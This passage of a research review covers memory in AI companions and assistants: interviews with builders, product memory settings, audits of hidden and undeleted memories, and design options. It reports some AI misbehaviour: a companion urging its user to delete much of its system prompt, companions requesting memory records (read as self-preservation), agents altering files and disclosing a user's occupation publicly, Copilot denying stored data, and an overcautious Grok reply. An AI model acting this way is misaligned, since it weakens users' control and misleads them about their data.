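None of these benchmarks tested refusals in companions, and stronger models will probably break fewer rules. But a heartbeat gives even a reliable model many chances to fail. Suppose a model wakes every 30 minutes and, 99% of the time, obeys an instruction to stay silent. With 48 wake-ups a day, it will send an unwanted message about every other day. OpenClaw also relies on its prompt to keep the model silent. Users can set active hours, outside which the scheduler doesn't run the heartbeat, but this setting is off by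 default.

Code is also limited because it can act only on what it can detect. It can easily check the time, but Leon needs a model to decide whether "maybe later" is a refusal. If the model gets this wrong, the code will enforce the mistake.

### Why builders still felt that the agent chose

Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37. Nine regarded their agents as romantic partners, and the relationships had lasted from three months to two years. Six had no programming experience before they started, but all ten had built or modified some part of the system, such as its memory files, wake-ups or tools, so they were better placed than most users to see their companions as software.

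Despite knowing this, they experienced the agent as someone with a will of its own. The woman whose agent looked up the school said that a program had woken it, but that its choice of activity was "something he decided at that moment". Another, who had set up a monitoring program to report on her to her companion, said she knew that AI had no consciousness, but the result felt more like a being with a soul. A third said that an independent personality, even a simulated one, was the core of an AI partner for her.

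The first woman's distinction is technically right, up to a point. Her timer did not specify the school, and the model could have done something else. Feng and colleagues found the same arrangement in much of the code, where a program triggers the model without specifying what it should do. They connect her reaction to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of treating a system as though it had aims because this helps make sense of it. But much of what she attributed to the agent's decision may have come from other sources, including her own prompt and the rule that retrieved that memory.

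*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes the same tension between knowing that a chatbot is a program and attributing intentions to it. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), people in relationships with AI reported that improvements such as larger memory limits deepened the relationship and made the companion seem more autonomous. Some also saw a companion's request for "memory documents" (records of the relationship) as a sign of a self-preservation instinct. A model can make this request without having that instinct, but users who believe it has one have a reason to keep the records.

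Seeing the agent as an independent being also influenced what the women built. The one with the school went to great trouble to connect an email account so that her agent could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. The agent used the account only a few times, but she did not regret the effort. Another woman's agent rarely returned to the file of wishes she had made for it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) offers a possible explanation, arguing that companions engage people's urge to give care as well as their need to receive it, which few other objects of attachment do.

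Users could also loosen the controls on their agents because the agents seemed to want it. One woman deleted much of her agent's system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, after the agent complained that the prompt was too controlling and strongly suggested the change. The woman with the pen pals didn't want her agent to have a camera, even one that kept all its images on her own computer, because she saw the agent as her partner and wanted to look her best in front of him. She might reconsider if he asked strongly enough, perhaps with the camera pointing elsewhere.

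Users tended to set firm limits after something had gone wrong. One woman restricted her agent to reading files only after it had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. Another woman's agent revealed her occupation in a public forum post. She had it delete and revise the post, and it generally consulted her afterwards, but it's unclear from the interview whether any code required this. A third woman got tired of correcting an agent that kept choosing the wrong tools, and gradually spent more time with a different model.

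These accounts come from women who had posted publicly about their companions on one social media platform, so they were probably more committed than most users. The researchers did not check the women's systems. They also did not interview anyone who used only an assistant, so the study cannot rule out that people who build assistants feel that the software makes choices of its own too.

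## How much of the memory users can see, check and delete

Some of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed could open their companions' memory files because they had set those files up. Most people use a commercial product and can see only what its settings show them. Two of the largest companies rebuilt those settings in 2026. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's itemised list of memories with a summary, while Anthropic replaced Claude's summary with an itemised list.

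### What the products let users do

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short entries, which users could read and delete one by one. The model usually added an entry only after a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", in which background software builds memories from many past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, introduces a version that no longer depends on the list. One advantage is that the new version rewrites the memory of a planned trip once the trip is over, whereas the old list could still describe a user as about to visit Singapore after she had come home.

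Users can review what ChatGPT remembers on a page called the memory summary. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, don't suit a summary, or come from sources it doesn't display individually. Those details can still shape replies, so they act as memory hidden from the user. ChatGPT may also list sources under a reply, such as an old chat or an email, but that list can be incomplete too.

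Some users disliked the change. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says the old entries had served as "a lightweight configuration layer", not as casual personalisation. A summary that the software keeps rewriting is poorly suited to that purpose. Someone who had stored a companion's character in those entries would have the same problem. Users can switch back to the list where that option is available.

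Removing information from ChatGPT can take several steps. A user who wants to remove every mention of her divorce may have to delete both the chat in which she brought it up and a separate saved memory, because deleting one doesn't delete the other. She also has to remove any stored file that mentions the divorce and disconnect any linked email account that does. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up, but it doesn't delete the source. Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats either, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if she turns memory back on. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

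Claude now saves memories during the conversation as short files, sorted by topic. Users can read, edit or delete each one, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* tells them that the list contains everything Claude remembers. The older version, which some business customers still have, writes one summary and updates it every 24 hours. Deleting a conversation also removes its contribution to that summary. The new itemised list is easier to read but takes more work to clear, because the memories from a deleted conversation stay until the user deletes them too.

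By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Users can let it store these subjects, and they then see a notice each time it does. A few things stay out of memory whatever the user chooses, including criminal history and immigration status, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. These defaults suit an assistant better than a companion, because someone who talks to Claude about her depression every evening has to opt in before it will store the subject.

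Google shows Gemini's users less of what it remembers. They can write their own entries, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains, and they can review and delete their past activity. But to learn what Gemini has taken from earlier chats, they largely have to ask it, which works only if its answers about its own memory are accurate. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) suggests asking whether a reply used any information from past chats. On a product page, Google promises only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used from connected sources, and advises users to ask for more if it doesn't.

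### What five agents stored and what they showed

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) checked how much of an agent's memory users could see in practice. In June and July 2026, they tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Replika and Microsoft Copilot over about 3,800 sessions. They invented two people and gave each 83 attributes, from diet and hobbies to income, illnesses and experience of domestic violence. They favoured unlikely details, such as a rare chronic illness in a young adult, so that an agent could not easily guess them.

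A language model then wrote conversations in which each invented person mentioned these details while getting help with ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email or planning a budget. In the basic condition, nobody asked the agent to remember anything. The researchers deleted the chats but kept the long-term memory, then looked for each attribute in three ways. They read the product's memory page, asked the agent what it remembered about the user, and asked a targeted question about each attribute.

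| Product | On the memory page | In answer to the general question | In answer to targeted questions | Found in at least one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |

All percentages are shares of the 83 attributes. Jarin and colleagues report the gap between the share revealed by targeted questions and the share visible on the memory page. The fourth column is the visible share plus this gap. Replika's total is calculated from their average for the five products.

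On average, the memory pages showed 21% of the attributes and targeted questions recovered 42%, a gap of 21.2 percentage points. This average doesn't describe any of the products well, because the gap was more than 30 points for ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and below 10 for Replika and Claude.

A low figure in the first column can also mean that the agent stored little. Claude's page showed fewer attributes than ChatGPT's, but it showed 21 of the 26 that the researchers found in Claude's memory by any method, the highest share of the five agents. Replika's page showed 32 of 49, and ChatGPT's showed 33 of 67, or about half.

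Claude's page was incomplete, even though its gap was zero. The page and the targeted questions each turned up 21 attributes, but five that the researchers found by asking were missing from the page.

In another condition, where the conversations included pasted text with phrases such as "remember this", Copilot's page showed 39.8% of the attributes. The page may mainly list what the user appears to have asked Copilot to keep, while the agent can also draw on information that nobody asked it to store. A user who opened the page after an ordinary conversation would find it empty and conclude that Copilot had stored nothing about her.

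Asking the agent what it remembers is not a reliable alternative. When the researchers asked Claude, it named 6% of the attributes, far fewer than its own page listed. Copilot denied having one invented person's date of birth, then gave it in response to a different prompt. ChatGPT revealed 71% of the attributes at least once, but only 35% of its individual answers to targeted questions contained the right detail. So if a user asks ChatGPT once whether it has stored information about her illness, a "no" is weak evidence that it hasn't. This is a particular problem for Gemini users, because asking is their main way to check.

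Some of the apparently hidden memory may have come from chats the researchers had just deleted, if the deletion hadn't fully taken effect. Users couldn't have seen that information on the memory page either, but the cause would be slow deletion rather than a separate hidden store. The audit was also narrow, with only two invented people on free accounts, and the products have changed. Anthropic moved most users to the topic list around the time of the audit, so Claude's figures may describe the older summary. The researchers used ChatGPT's saved-memories controls, which are no longer the default. The audit didn't include Character.AI, so Replika was the only dedicated companion it tested.

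### What remained after deletion

Jarin and colleagues next deleted the stored memories as well as the chats, waited 48 hours and repeated their questions. The share of answers to targeted questions that revealed the right detail changed as follows in the basic condition:

| Product | Chats deleted, memory kept | Chats and memory deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% |
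| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Deletion worked almost completely for Claude and Gemini, although the researchers could not use Gemini's option for deleting all memories and deleted the account's activity instead. All five agents answered the same questions about the same invented people, so these near-zero results suggest that lucky guesses explain little of what the other three revealed.

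After deletion, ChatGPT could still describe one person's ulcerative colitis and estrangement from their parents. Replika revealed medical conditions and a history of self-harm, which a person might later regret telling a companion. In the pasted-text condition, even Gemini revealed something in 7.9% of its answers to targeted questions after deletion.

Copilot's results are hard to interpret. Deletion made almost no difference in the basic condition, but in the condition with pasted text, only 1.9% of its answers revealed anything after deletion. A product that always ignored deletion requests would not produce both results. More likely, deletion failed or was slow on some accounts, and with so few accounts, one failure could change the result substantially.

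Slow deletion could also explain part of ChatGPT's figure, because OpenAI warns that deletions and memory updates take time to spread through its systems. The researchers chose a 48-hour wait to allow for such delays. Repeating the questions after a month or more would help show whether the information was deleted late or not at all. In both cases the user sees an empty memory page and cannot confirm that the company has honoured her legal right to delete her data.

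### Who starts ChatGPT's memories, and how accurate they are

The audit used invented people, but two other studies looked at memories that ChatGPT had written about real users, under the older system with the itemised list. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their own records from OpenAI and donated them. The records contain 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people, each with the message that came just before it.

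In 96% of cases, the user's message contained no request to remember anything. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found nearly the same share, 95%, in 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", and Zaman and Hoque also allowed for misspellings and several languages. Such searches miss requests in unusual wording, so the true shares may be slightly lower. Still, the results were similar for two quite different groups of users, and it's safe to say that the system saved nearly all of these memories without being asked.

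Users may still welcome these memories. Many people would be annoyed to have to tell an assistant to remember their dog's name, and more annoyed to have to tell a companion. But users who never asked for a memory have less reason to check it. A notice can help, and OpenAI says on one help page that ChatGPT tells users when it saves or updates a saved memory. When Zaman and Hoque tested this, the notice did not appear every time, though they don't report how often it was missing.

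The evidence suggests that ChatGPT stores sensitive information such as health details without an explicit request, although according to the same help page, it is trained not to. Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of their participants. In the audit, ChatGPT could be prompted to reveal most of the health attributes of invented users who had not asked it to store them.

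Zaman and Hoque classed 41% of the updates as health disclosures, but most of these recorded only facts like age, gender or occupation. 260 of the updates, just under 4% of the total, recorded symptoms or stigmatised conditions such as mental illness and drug use.

Zaman and Hoque also argue that the software turns passing complaints into lasting traits. One entry, whose details they altered for privacy, describes the user as having a persistent dry cough and a mild fever in the evenings. Months later, the entry would still describe her that way, though she had presumably recovered. They give examples but no count, so it isn't clear how common this is. OpenAI's newer system, which revises memories as time passes, may reduce the problem.

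Dash and colleagues also found psychological content in 52% of the entries, most often a wish or a goal. According to one entry, the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family, and was looking for more companionship. That entry came from a general-purpose chatbot, but it contains exactly the kind of information a companion's developers would want the model to have.

### How faithful the entries were

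Dash and colleagues compared the memory entries with what the users had written. By their measure of text overlap, 84% of the wording in the entries appeared somewhere in the user's history. Some of this overlap may be coincidental, because a long history contains many words. When they compared each entry with only the message before it, the overlap was 47%.

They also used the model GPT-4o to judge whether each entry followed from the history. It rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two researchers checked 50 entries and agreed with its ratings about 94% of the time.

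The weaker entries show how easily ChatGPT can turn a request into a false claim about the user. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else. Another asked for cheap meals that would give more energy, and ChatGPT recorded a wish to improve energy levels through diet, which GPT-4o accepted as a logical inference. Some entries got low ratings only because they drew on an uploaded file that GPT-4o didn't have access to, so the true rate of unsupported entries may be below 4%.

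But the history that GPT-4o read included earlier memory entries as well as the user's messages, so an old mistake could count as support for a new one. When GPT-4o saw only the latest message, the average rating it gave fell from 4.25 to 3.4 out of 5, though much of that drop must come from entries that properly drew on earlier messages.

The entries were mostly accurate. Participants with memories had about 32 on average, of which roughly three would be weakly supported or unsupported. With the itemised list, a user could find and delete those three in a few minutes. This is harder with a summary, which may combine a wrong entry with several correct ones in the same sentence or not show it at all.

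Both studies relied on memory entries in the data that users can download from OpenAI. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 ChatGPT no longer showed individual entries by default and that, as far as they could tell, the download no longer included them. Researchers therefore can't simply repeat either study on the current system.

Comparing an entry with the conversation can show whether they match, but not whether the software saved the right things. Dash and colleagues' participants sent 22,971 messages in the conversations that produced memories, and about 9% of those messages led to an entry. Most of the rest were probably not worth saving, but the list wouldn't show a user the ones that were.

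### What a list of memories leaves out

The companion Lita ran for a month while two of its three memory layers accumulated nothing, which shows how much can be missing from an agent's memory even when users can read a list of what it has stored. Ikeda and Ishikawa could trace this in detail because they had the source code, the complete logs and a questionnaire from Lita's nine users.

The software could not recognise similar observations, so all 402 it wrote about users kept their starting confidence. Lita could hold twelve observations about each user, three in each of four categories. When a category was full, the software was supposed to drop the entry with the lowest confidence. Because all the entries had the same confidence, it dropped the oldest instead, however well that entry described the person.

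The users knew none of this when they filled in the questionnaire. Ikeda and Ishikawa showed them seven statements drawn from Lita's notes about itself. Users agreed most with the four about its tastes and manner, such as being sensitive to sound, which got 72% agreement. The claim about sound matched Lita's behaviour, since words to do with sound appeared in 18% of the messages Lita sent unprompted and 3.5% of users' messages. The researchers did not check the other three claims about tastes and manner.

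Users also gave Lita credit for its memory, rating its consistency at 72% of the scale and its recall slightly lower. The credit for recall seems fair, since the layer for plain facts kept all 253 of its entries. Users rated its understanding of their interests at exactly 50%, although the store meant to model each user had discarded most of what it recorded.

The nine participants largely rejected claims about their relationship with Lita. The three statements about it got 22% agreement, and only one participant agreed that Lita felt itself changing and growing through its conversations. The statement "Felt that Lita understood me" scored 24% of the scale. Six participants described Lita as someone they didn't really know yet, and one called it a drifting ghost.

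Ikeda and Ishikawa explain the pattern by what users can observe. Users can tell from the messages whether a companion talks about sounds a lot, and they can judge whether they feel understood. They notice when the companion brings up something they said last week, and sometimes when it forgets, but they see no sign of an observation that the software discards and never uses. They may then assume that the whole memory works as well as the part that recalled what they said.

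This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because the questionnaire was anonymous and the researchers could not match anyone's ratings to what Lita had stored about that person. Seven of the nine also had sessions of under five minutes. After a month of such short chats, few people would feel understood, whether or not the memory worked.

For the person who talked to Lita most, the software wrote 61 observations and kept 12. For the person who talked to it least, it wrote 15 and kept 10. The lists these two users could call up would have looked much alike, and neither would have shown that the first person had lost 49 observations and the second five. Ikeda and Ishikawa sum up this gap between what is stored and how it changed as "contents are not dynamics". To spot the loss, a user would need to know how many observations the software had written, merged and discarded, and only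 the operator's logs contained those numbers.

Even a memory system that works properly discards some entries, so such figures would need interpreting. Ikeda and Ishikawa simulated a repaired version of the layer that held Lita's notes about itself. The repaired layer merged about a quarter of the 184 entries and still discarded 87, because it had room for only 50. People may also disagree about what counts as a loss. Two members of the research team judged whether the second note in each of 100 pairs added anything to the first. They agreed on 58 pairs, which is hardly better than chance.

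Across ten accounts, including one developer's, the system tended to keep the smallest share of its observations about the people who sent the most messages. If a commercial companion had the same fault, it would lose the largest share of its observations about its most devoted users, whose memory pages would be full.

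## Whether to show memory to the user: the design choices

A list of Lita's memories would not have shown its users how much it had lost, but a user who can read such a list can at least correct what is on it. Whether a companion should offer one is disputed, partly because "showing memory" can refer to three separate choices:

- whether the user can open the store and read it;
- whether the agent mentions, during a conversation, that it is using a memory;
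- whether the user can change what the software keeps or where it may use it.

Suppose a user once told her companion that her father drinks, and now asks for ideas for his birthday. The companion could suggest afternoon tea without saying why, or explain that it is avoiding bars because of what she said. Either way, the product may or may not have a page that lists this memory. If it does, she may be able to read the memory but not delete it, or delete it but not restrict it to conversations about her family.

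A companion can recall things without comment and still let the user see its stored memories. One person Guo and colleagues interviewed wanted both. This user liked it when a companion asked whether the last batch of jasmine had dried yet, without announcing that it remembered, but also wanted to edit the stored memories and mark entries as outdated or wrong. The question about the jasmine would have sounded just as natural if the user could see the stored memories.

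### The case for leaving memory unannounced

Friends seldom explain how they know something, and a companion that keeps saying "I remember" sounds mechanical and showy. However, another interviewee, who writes long romances with an AI, liked explicit callbacks when the purpose was to revisit the past, as long as the details were right. These preferences concern how the agent words its replies, and they aren't an argument against a memory page in the settings.

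People who use companions for role-play have more to lose from visible memory. One said that a character who remembers unprompted feels like a real person. A tender gesture loses some of its charm when the user sees it listed in a database, and a "memory saved" notice in the middle of a scene would be worse. But memory errors also disrupt scenes. In one user's story, two years had passed and a character's grades had improved, but the AI went back to writing the character as a poor student. Another user had to tell the AI that an episode in a character's romantic past had never happened. If users can't edit the memories themselves, they have to stop the story and argue with the character. Memory that users can view and edit can therefore help immersion, as long as it doesn't interrupt the story.

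Managing records is also work, and many people won't do it. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, gave 15 people a chatbot with a memory page and asked them to imagine that they had told it something they didn't want it to keep. Only three found the page on their own. Seven asked the chatbot to forget or stop keeping the information, and two deleted the conversation. This is a good reason not to rely on users to manage a list of memories, but a weak objection to having one, since people who never open it are no worse off. The software's default behaviour will therefore matter more to most users than the page.

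Showing users what a chatbot remembers can also make them uneasy. In *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023) had 169 people talk to a chatbot about flossing over three weeks. Some used a version that never mentioned their earlier remarks, and others used one that repeated them word for word. According to the summary by Rahman, Nasri and colleagues (2026) in *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind*, references to earlier sessions can make a chatbot more engaging, but verbatim repetition can heighten privacy concerns. They describe a similar problem with CareCall, a voice chatbot for public-health check-ins. Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024) found, from 1,252 call logs and nine interviews, that its repeated references to chronic conditions made people uncomfortable.

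In both cases, what the chatbot said bothered people, so using memories silently would avoid much of the problem. But Guo and colleagues point out that telling a companion not to raise a topic doesn't give it permission to use that topic covertly. If the user had asked her companion to leave her father's drinking alone, steering her away from bars would arguably break that agreement, and she might never notice.

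Users can find it unpleasant to read what an AI has stored about them. Earlier research that Xu and colleagues review found that people are often surprised by what an AI has kept, and uncomfortable when its inferences seem inaccurate. This could be worse with a companion, because few people want to discover that their confidant has recorded them as needy. Hiding such an entry would spare the user's feelings, but the software would still use it.

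### The case for letting users see it

The most practical reason to show memory is that it contains mistakes. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested an emotional-support companion called PAIR with 19 adults over 14 days and 1,093 sessions. PAIR first interviewed each person about their life, coping habits and current concerns. Each evening, a model summarized the day in up to 150 words, including any corrections, and the software added this summary to later prompts.

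One participant found that PAIR relied too heavily on the opening interview and treated occasional activities as habits: "I don't do them like every day." Twelve of the 19 participants said that PAIR had forgotten earlier context, and six described confusion about when events had happened or how they were related. In one case, PAIR treated something from three days before as current, even after the user had corrected it.

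Users could correct PAIR in conversation or in a feedback form, but the corrections often didn't last. Six participants said that PAIR took their feedback into account, though one had to repeat it two or three times. Nine said that corrections didn't last, or that they had stopped making them. The study doesn't establish why, but the summary was limited to 150 words, so some corrections may have been lost when the model rewrote it.

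A memory page would have shown these users whether a correction had not been saved or had been saved but not used, though it would not have made the model use a saved correction. Despite the errors, users gave PAIR an average of 5.37 out of 7 for coming to understand them over time, and its average helpfulness rating rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of this was due to memory.

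Consent is another reason to show memory, since a person who tells a companion something hasn't necessarily agreed that it may keep it. Xu and colleagues collected 179 incidents from 146 American adults who had told an AI something and later wished it would forget. Some had been distressed, short of sleep or drunk at the time. Others had needed to share private details to get advice about sex, law or a relationship, but didn't want to leave a lasting record. The researchers recruited only people with such an experience, so the survey doesn't show how common these regrets are.

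Guo and colleagues distinguish permission to keep information, permission to use it in a particular context, and permission to mention it. One of their interviewees had deliberately started a new conversation and didn't want an old personal issue to carry over into it. An agent could ask before each use, but that would be tiresome, and a question like "May I bring up your father's drinking?" would itself raise the subject. A settings page lets users give or withdraw permission when they choose, without having to discuss the subject with the agent.

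A user may also want to know why she got a particular reply. Quan and colleagues propose linking replies to the memories that the software retrieved. The user planning her father's birthday could then see that the software had retrieved the entry about his drinking before suggesting tea, and correct the entry if he had since stopped. The link would show what the software put in the prompt, but not how the model used it. Putting a link under every affectionate message would bring back the feeling that the companion is reading from a file, so it probably makes sense for a companion to show the link only when the user asks.

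### Deciding when to use a memory and when to mention it

An open store doesn't tell the agent when a memory belongs in a conversation. Guo and colleagues drew eight themes from interviews with eight users and turned seven of them into five checks, which a model is supposed to apply to each memory in order:

| Check | Question | A complaint from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whose information is this, and does it still hold? | A companion treated a cold from weeks earlier as current |
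| Permission | Is this use allowed now? | A companion kept returning to a painful experience after the user tried to move on |
| Added value | Would the reply be worse without it? | A user had to supply the same instructions and materials again |
| Timing | Why is now the right moment? | A character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe a remembered fear of thunder |
| Scope | Does the memory support this conclusion? | A companion treated a sometimes outgoing user as introverted everywhere |

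The validity check also covers invented memories and details about the wrong person. The permission check covers whether the user has closed a topic and how much control that user wants. A memory that fails the validity, permission or scope check is ruled out, even if it would be useful.

The remaining theme was that users preferred the model to continue naturally from past conversations rather than announce that it remembered them. This preference shaped the four ways the model can handle a memory: ignore it, let it influence the reply silently, mention it, or ask first. In the birthday example, the model should ignore the entry if the user has said that her father no longer drinks. If he still does, it can suggest tea without explaining why. It can mention his drinking if she asks why she has dreaded his past birthdays. If she once asked it to check before using anything about her family,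 it can ask whether there is anything it should plan around. That question doesn't reveal what the memory contains and is easy to decline.

The two AI judges preferred replies written with these instructions, perhaps largely because the instructions also contained general advice on conversation and style. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which the comparison replies were written with the same general advice but without the memory checks. For the model DeepSeek, the advantage of the full instructions fell from 41 and 35 percentage points, depending on the judge, to 10 and 9. This suggests that most of DeepSeek's improvement came from the general advice, although the test was small.

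The checks can also make a model too cautious. In one scenario, a user who had been losing sleep over a delayed project and a lease renewal said that "that thing" was keeping them awake. With the checks, Grok replied that it couldn't guess what the user meant. Without them, it named both worries and asked which one it was. Both judges seem right to have preferred the second reply.

These instructions are also only a prompt. To enforce a user's ban, the software would have to remove the forbidden entries before the model writes its reply.

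### Pages, notices and source labels

MeBo, the voice companion that Rahman and colleagues built to help older adults reminisce, has one of the more open memory pages. The page lists facts, health worries, conversational cues and plans. Each entry is labelled "You said this" or "MeBo noticed", so users can tell their own statements from MeBo's inferences. Users can edit or delete any entry.

The design came out of sessions with 11 people aged 63 to 78. They expected a companion to build on earlier conversations, but this also made them more concerned about where it stored their memories and who could see them. One participant wanted to be the one to start every conversation, which rules out much of what companion agents now do with a heartbeat.

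Another 20 people, aged 66 to 78, then tried MeBo in single 90-minute sessions. They used eight scenario cards to act out a year as Alex Mitchell, a fictional user. The researchers had already put Alex's memories in the account, but participants also drew on their own. They rated memory management at 83.3 out of 100, close to their ratings for the choice of persona (83.6) and recall across sessions (81.9). One participant said that being able to delete anything made them trust MeBo significantly more.

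These are good scores, but all nine of MeBo's features scored at least 75, and the study had no version without the memory page for comparison. Much of the stored history was Alex's, so participants had less to fear from it than they would from a year of their own personal disclosures. Seven of the 20 participants rated their intention to use MeBo at or below the middle of the scale.

Letting users edit a memory page is of limited use if their corrections don't carry over to the software's other memories and plans. For example, a user might delete the entry about her divorce after the software has already written a plan to ask about the custody hearing. Rahman and colleagues say that commercial chatbots and RECALLbot, a research chatbot that Zhaojun Jiang and colleagues presented in 2026, edit one memory without updating others that depend on it. MeBo is supposed to update the related facts,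 cues and plans when a user corrects the journal.

Quan and colleagues would add the source conversation and relevant dates to each entry, and mark whether it describes a temporary state or a lasting preference. This would help the PAIR user whose occasional activities were mistaken for habits. An entry reading "goes running, from the first interview, frequency unknown" is much less likely to be read as a routine than "goes running".

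With notices, users learn about a memory when the software saves it, while they still remember what they said. Notices suit an assistant better than a companion, because with a companion one might appear just after the user confesses something. FENCE, which Xu and colleagues designed, uses a less intrusive banner above the message box. The banner lists any sensitive topics the system has detected and shows whether the conversation will stay out of memory. One participant contrasted this with deleting information by hand, when no notification confirmed it was gone even after two deletions.

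Some participants wanted more proof than a banner. One asked the chatbot what it remembered and planned to check the memory page if still in doubt. Another proposed comparing how a protected conversation and an ordinary one appeared in the memory list. These tests are sensible, but the audit of ChatGPT, Copilot and others found that a product's memory page and chatbot can both be wrong.

### Editable files, topic limits and planned forgetting

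Some companions keep their memories in text files, which give users more freedom than a page of short entries. A user can rewrite a whole description of the relationship, keep a copy, or take the file to another model. Rahman and colleagues recommend keeping the record separate from any one model or service, because when the companion app Soulmate closed, its users lost their companions and the history they shared with them. Files are less helpful to people who wouldn't know what to change.

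With both files and pages, the user has to remove unwanted information after the software has saved it. FENCE lets users set limits in advance. Xu and colleagues used the incidents in their survey to derive 15 categories of information that people wanted an AI to forget, including health, finances, loneliness, poor self-image and difficult relationships. A model checks each message for these categories, and if a conversation matches one the user has selected, the software doesn't save that conversation to long-term memory. The chatbot can still use the information during that conversation.

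Fifteen people tried FENCE and a version with only the usual page and deletion controls, in varying order. Twelve found FENCE's handling of memory easier to understand, with a median rating of 4.5, compared with 3.5 for the other version. Median trust was also higher with FENCE, at 4 compared with 3. Mental effort was lower, at 3 compared with 4 on a nine-point scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Setting limits and deciding on exceptions also takes some thought. Participants tried each version briefly, with a scenario based on something they had once regretted sharing, so it's unclear whether they would still trust FENCE after its first serious mistake.

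Mistakes are likely. The researchers tested several models on 1,300 messages they had labelled by hand. The small model that runs inside FENCE found 82% of the sensitive categories, and 68% of those it flagged were correct. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%, with about the same share of false alarms. It makes sense for an assistant to err towards forgetting, because a miss puts a secret in its memory, while a false alarm usually means that the user has to repeat something later.

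That balance is different for a companion. FENCE switches on all 15 categories by default, and they cover romantic relationships, family, health, fear and grief. A companion with those settings would forget most of what its users came to talk about. FENCE also excludes the whole conversation when part of it is sensitive. One participant called this "not ideal" for a chat that has been running for months or years, as many companion chats do. The same participant noted that the software might flag a character's traumatic past as sensitive even when it is essential to the story.

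Limits on where the agent can use a memory may suit companions better than a ban on storing it. In an example from Quan and colleagues, the companion could use the details of a user's problem at work only when she talks about work, but could use her schedule when giving advice about sleep. This would preserve more of the relationship than forgetting the subject. It is harder to build, because the software has to recognise the topics of both the memory and the current conversation. Quan and colleagues suggest checking relevance and permission before the software retrieves a memory, partly because language models are poor judges of what is private in a given context.

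Planned forgetting gives a memory an end date that the user knows about, whereas decay formulas lower a memory's score without the user seeing it. FENCE never adds a protected conversation to memory and, by default, deletes it from the chat history after 24 hours. Users can extend this to three days or a week, or keep the conversation in their history without adding it to memory. Quan and colleagues suggest letting users set a retention period for each stored detail and mark events as finished. One person whom Guo and colleagues interviewed said "one week is enough" if a companion had to keep a passing mood, but would have preferred it not to keep the mood at all.

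A companion could forget a mood or a cold after a week, but nobody would want it to forget a bereavement on a timer. A model could propose how long to keep each memory and let the user change it, although checking these periods would bring back the work that automatic forgetting was meant to save. Several of MeBo's testers hoped to preserve some recordings or stories for their families, but not everything. One called the record of his conversations "the rough draft of me" and wanted to polish it before his daughter saw it. For him, an expiry date would be useful for the draft, but the finished version would have to be kept.

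### Whether seeing the memory makes a difference by itself

No experiment has yet firmly isolated the effect of visibility. Rahman and colleagues report that RECALLbot raised people's disclosure, trust and sense of social identity, but it combined long-term memory with user controls and a chatbot that shared things about itself, so any of these could have been responsible. MeBo and PAIR had no comparison group. Both versions in the FENCE study had a page that users could inspect, so the differences come from the topic limits and how the software displayed them. Cox and colleagues changed how a chatbot spoke about the past, not whether users could open a record of it.

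The closest attempt seems to be a 2025 pilot by Zhicheng Yan, Joel Fischer and Jérémie Clos. According to Xu and colleagues, hidden memory lowered users' assessments of a chatbot, while memory that the chatbot displayed improved them. This is encouraging for open designs, but a pilot is weak evidence. Higher ratings also don't always mean that users benefit. A page that makes users trust a companion more but omits half of what it has stored may leave them worse off. The case for showing users the stored memory rests mainly on correction and consent, so it would hold even if their trust didn't change.

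A better experiment would give everyone the same companion, with the same memories and rules for using them. One randomly chosen group would have no memory page, another could read the page, and a third could also edit it. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of being able to see the memory, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of being able to edit it. The researchers would need to plant a few errors to find out whether people notice them. They would also need to record who opens the page, since the FENCE study suggests that many people never would.

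## How memory changes what users tell and what they are told

A companion's memory affects the conversation whether or not the user can see what is stored. People who feel remembered may say more about themselves, which gives the software more to store. This stored information can change the companion's answers, including its advice. The evidence for the first effect comes from small studies and a simulation. Researchers have tested the second effect on many more models, though mostly with invented users.

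### Feeling remembered and opening up

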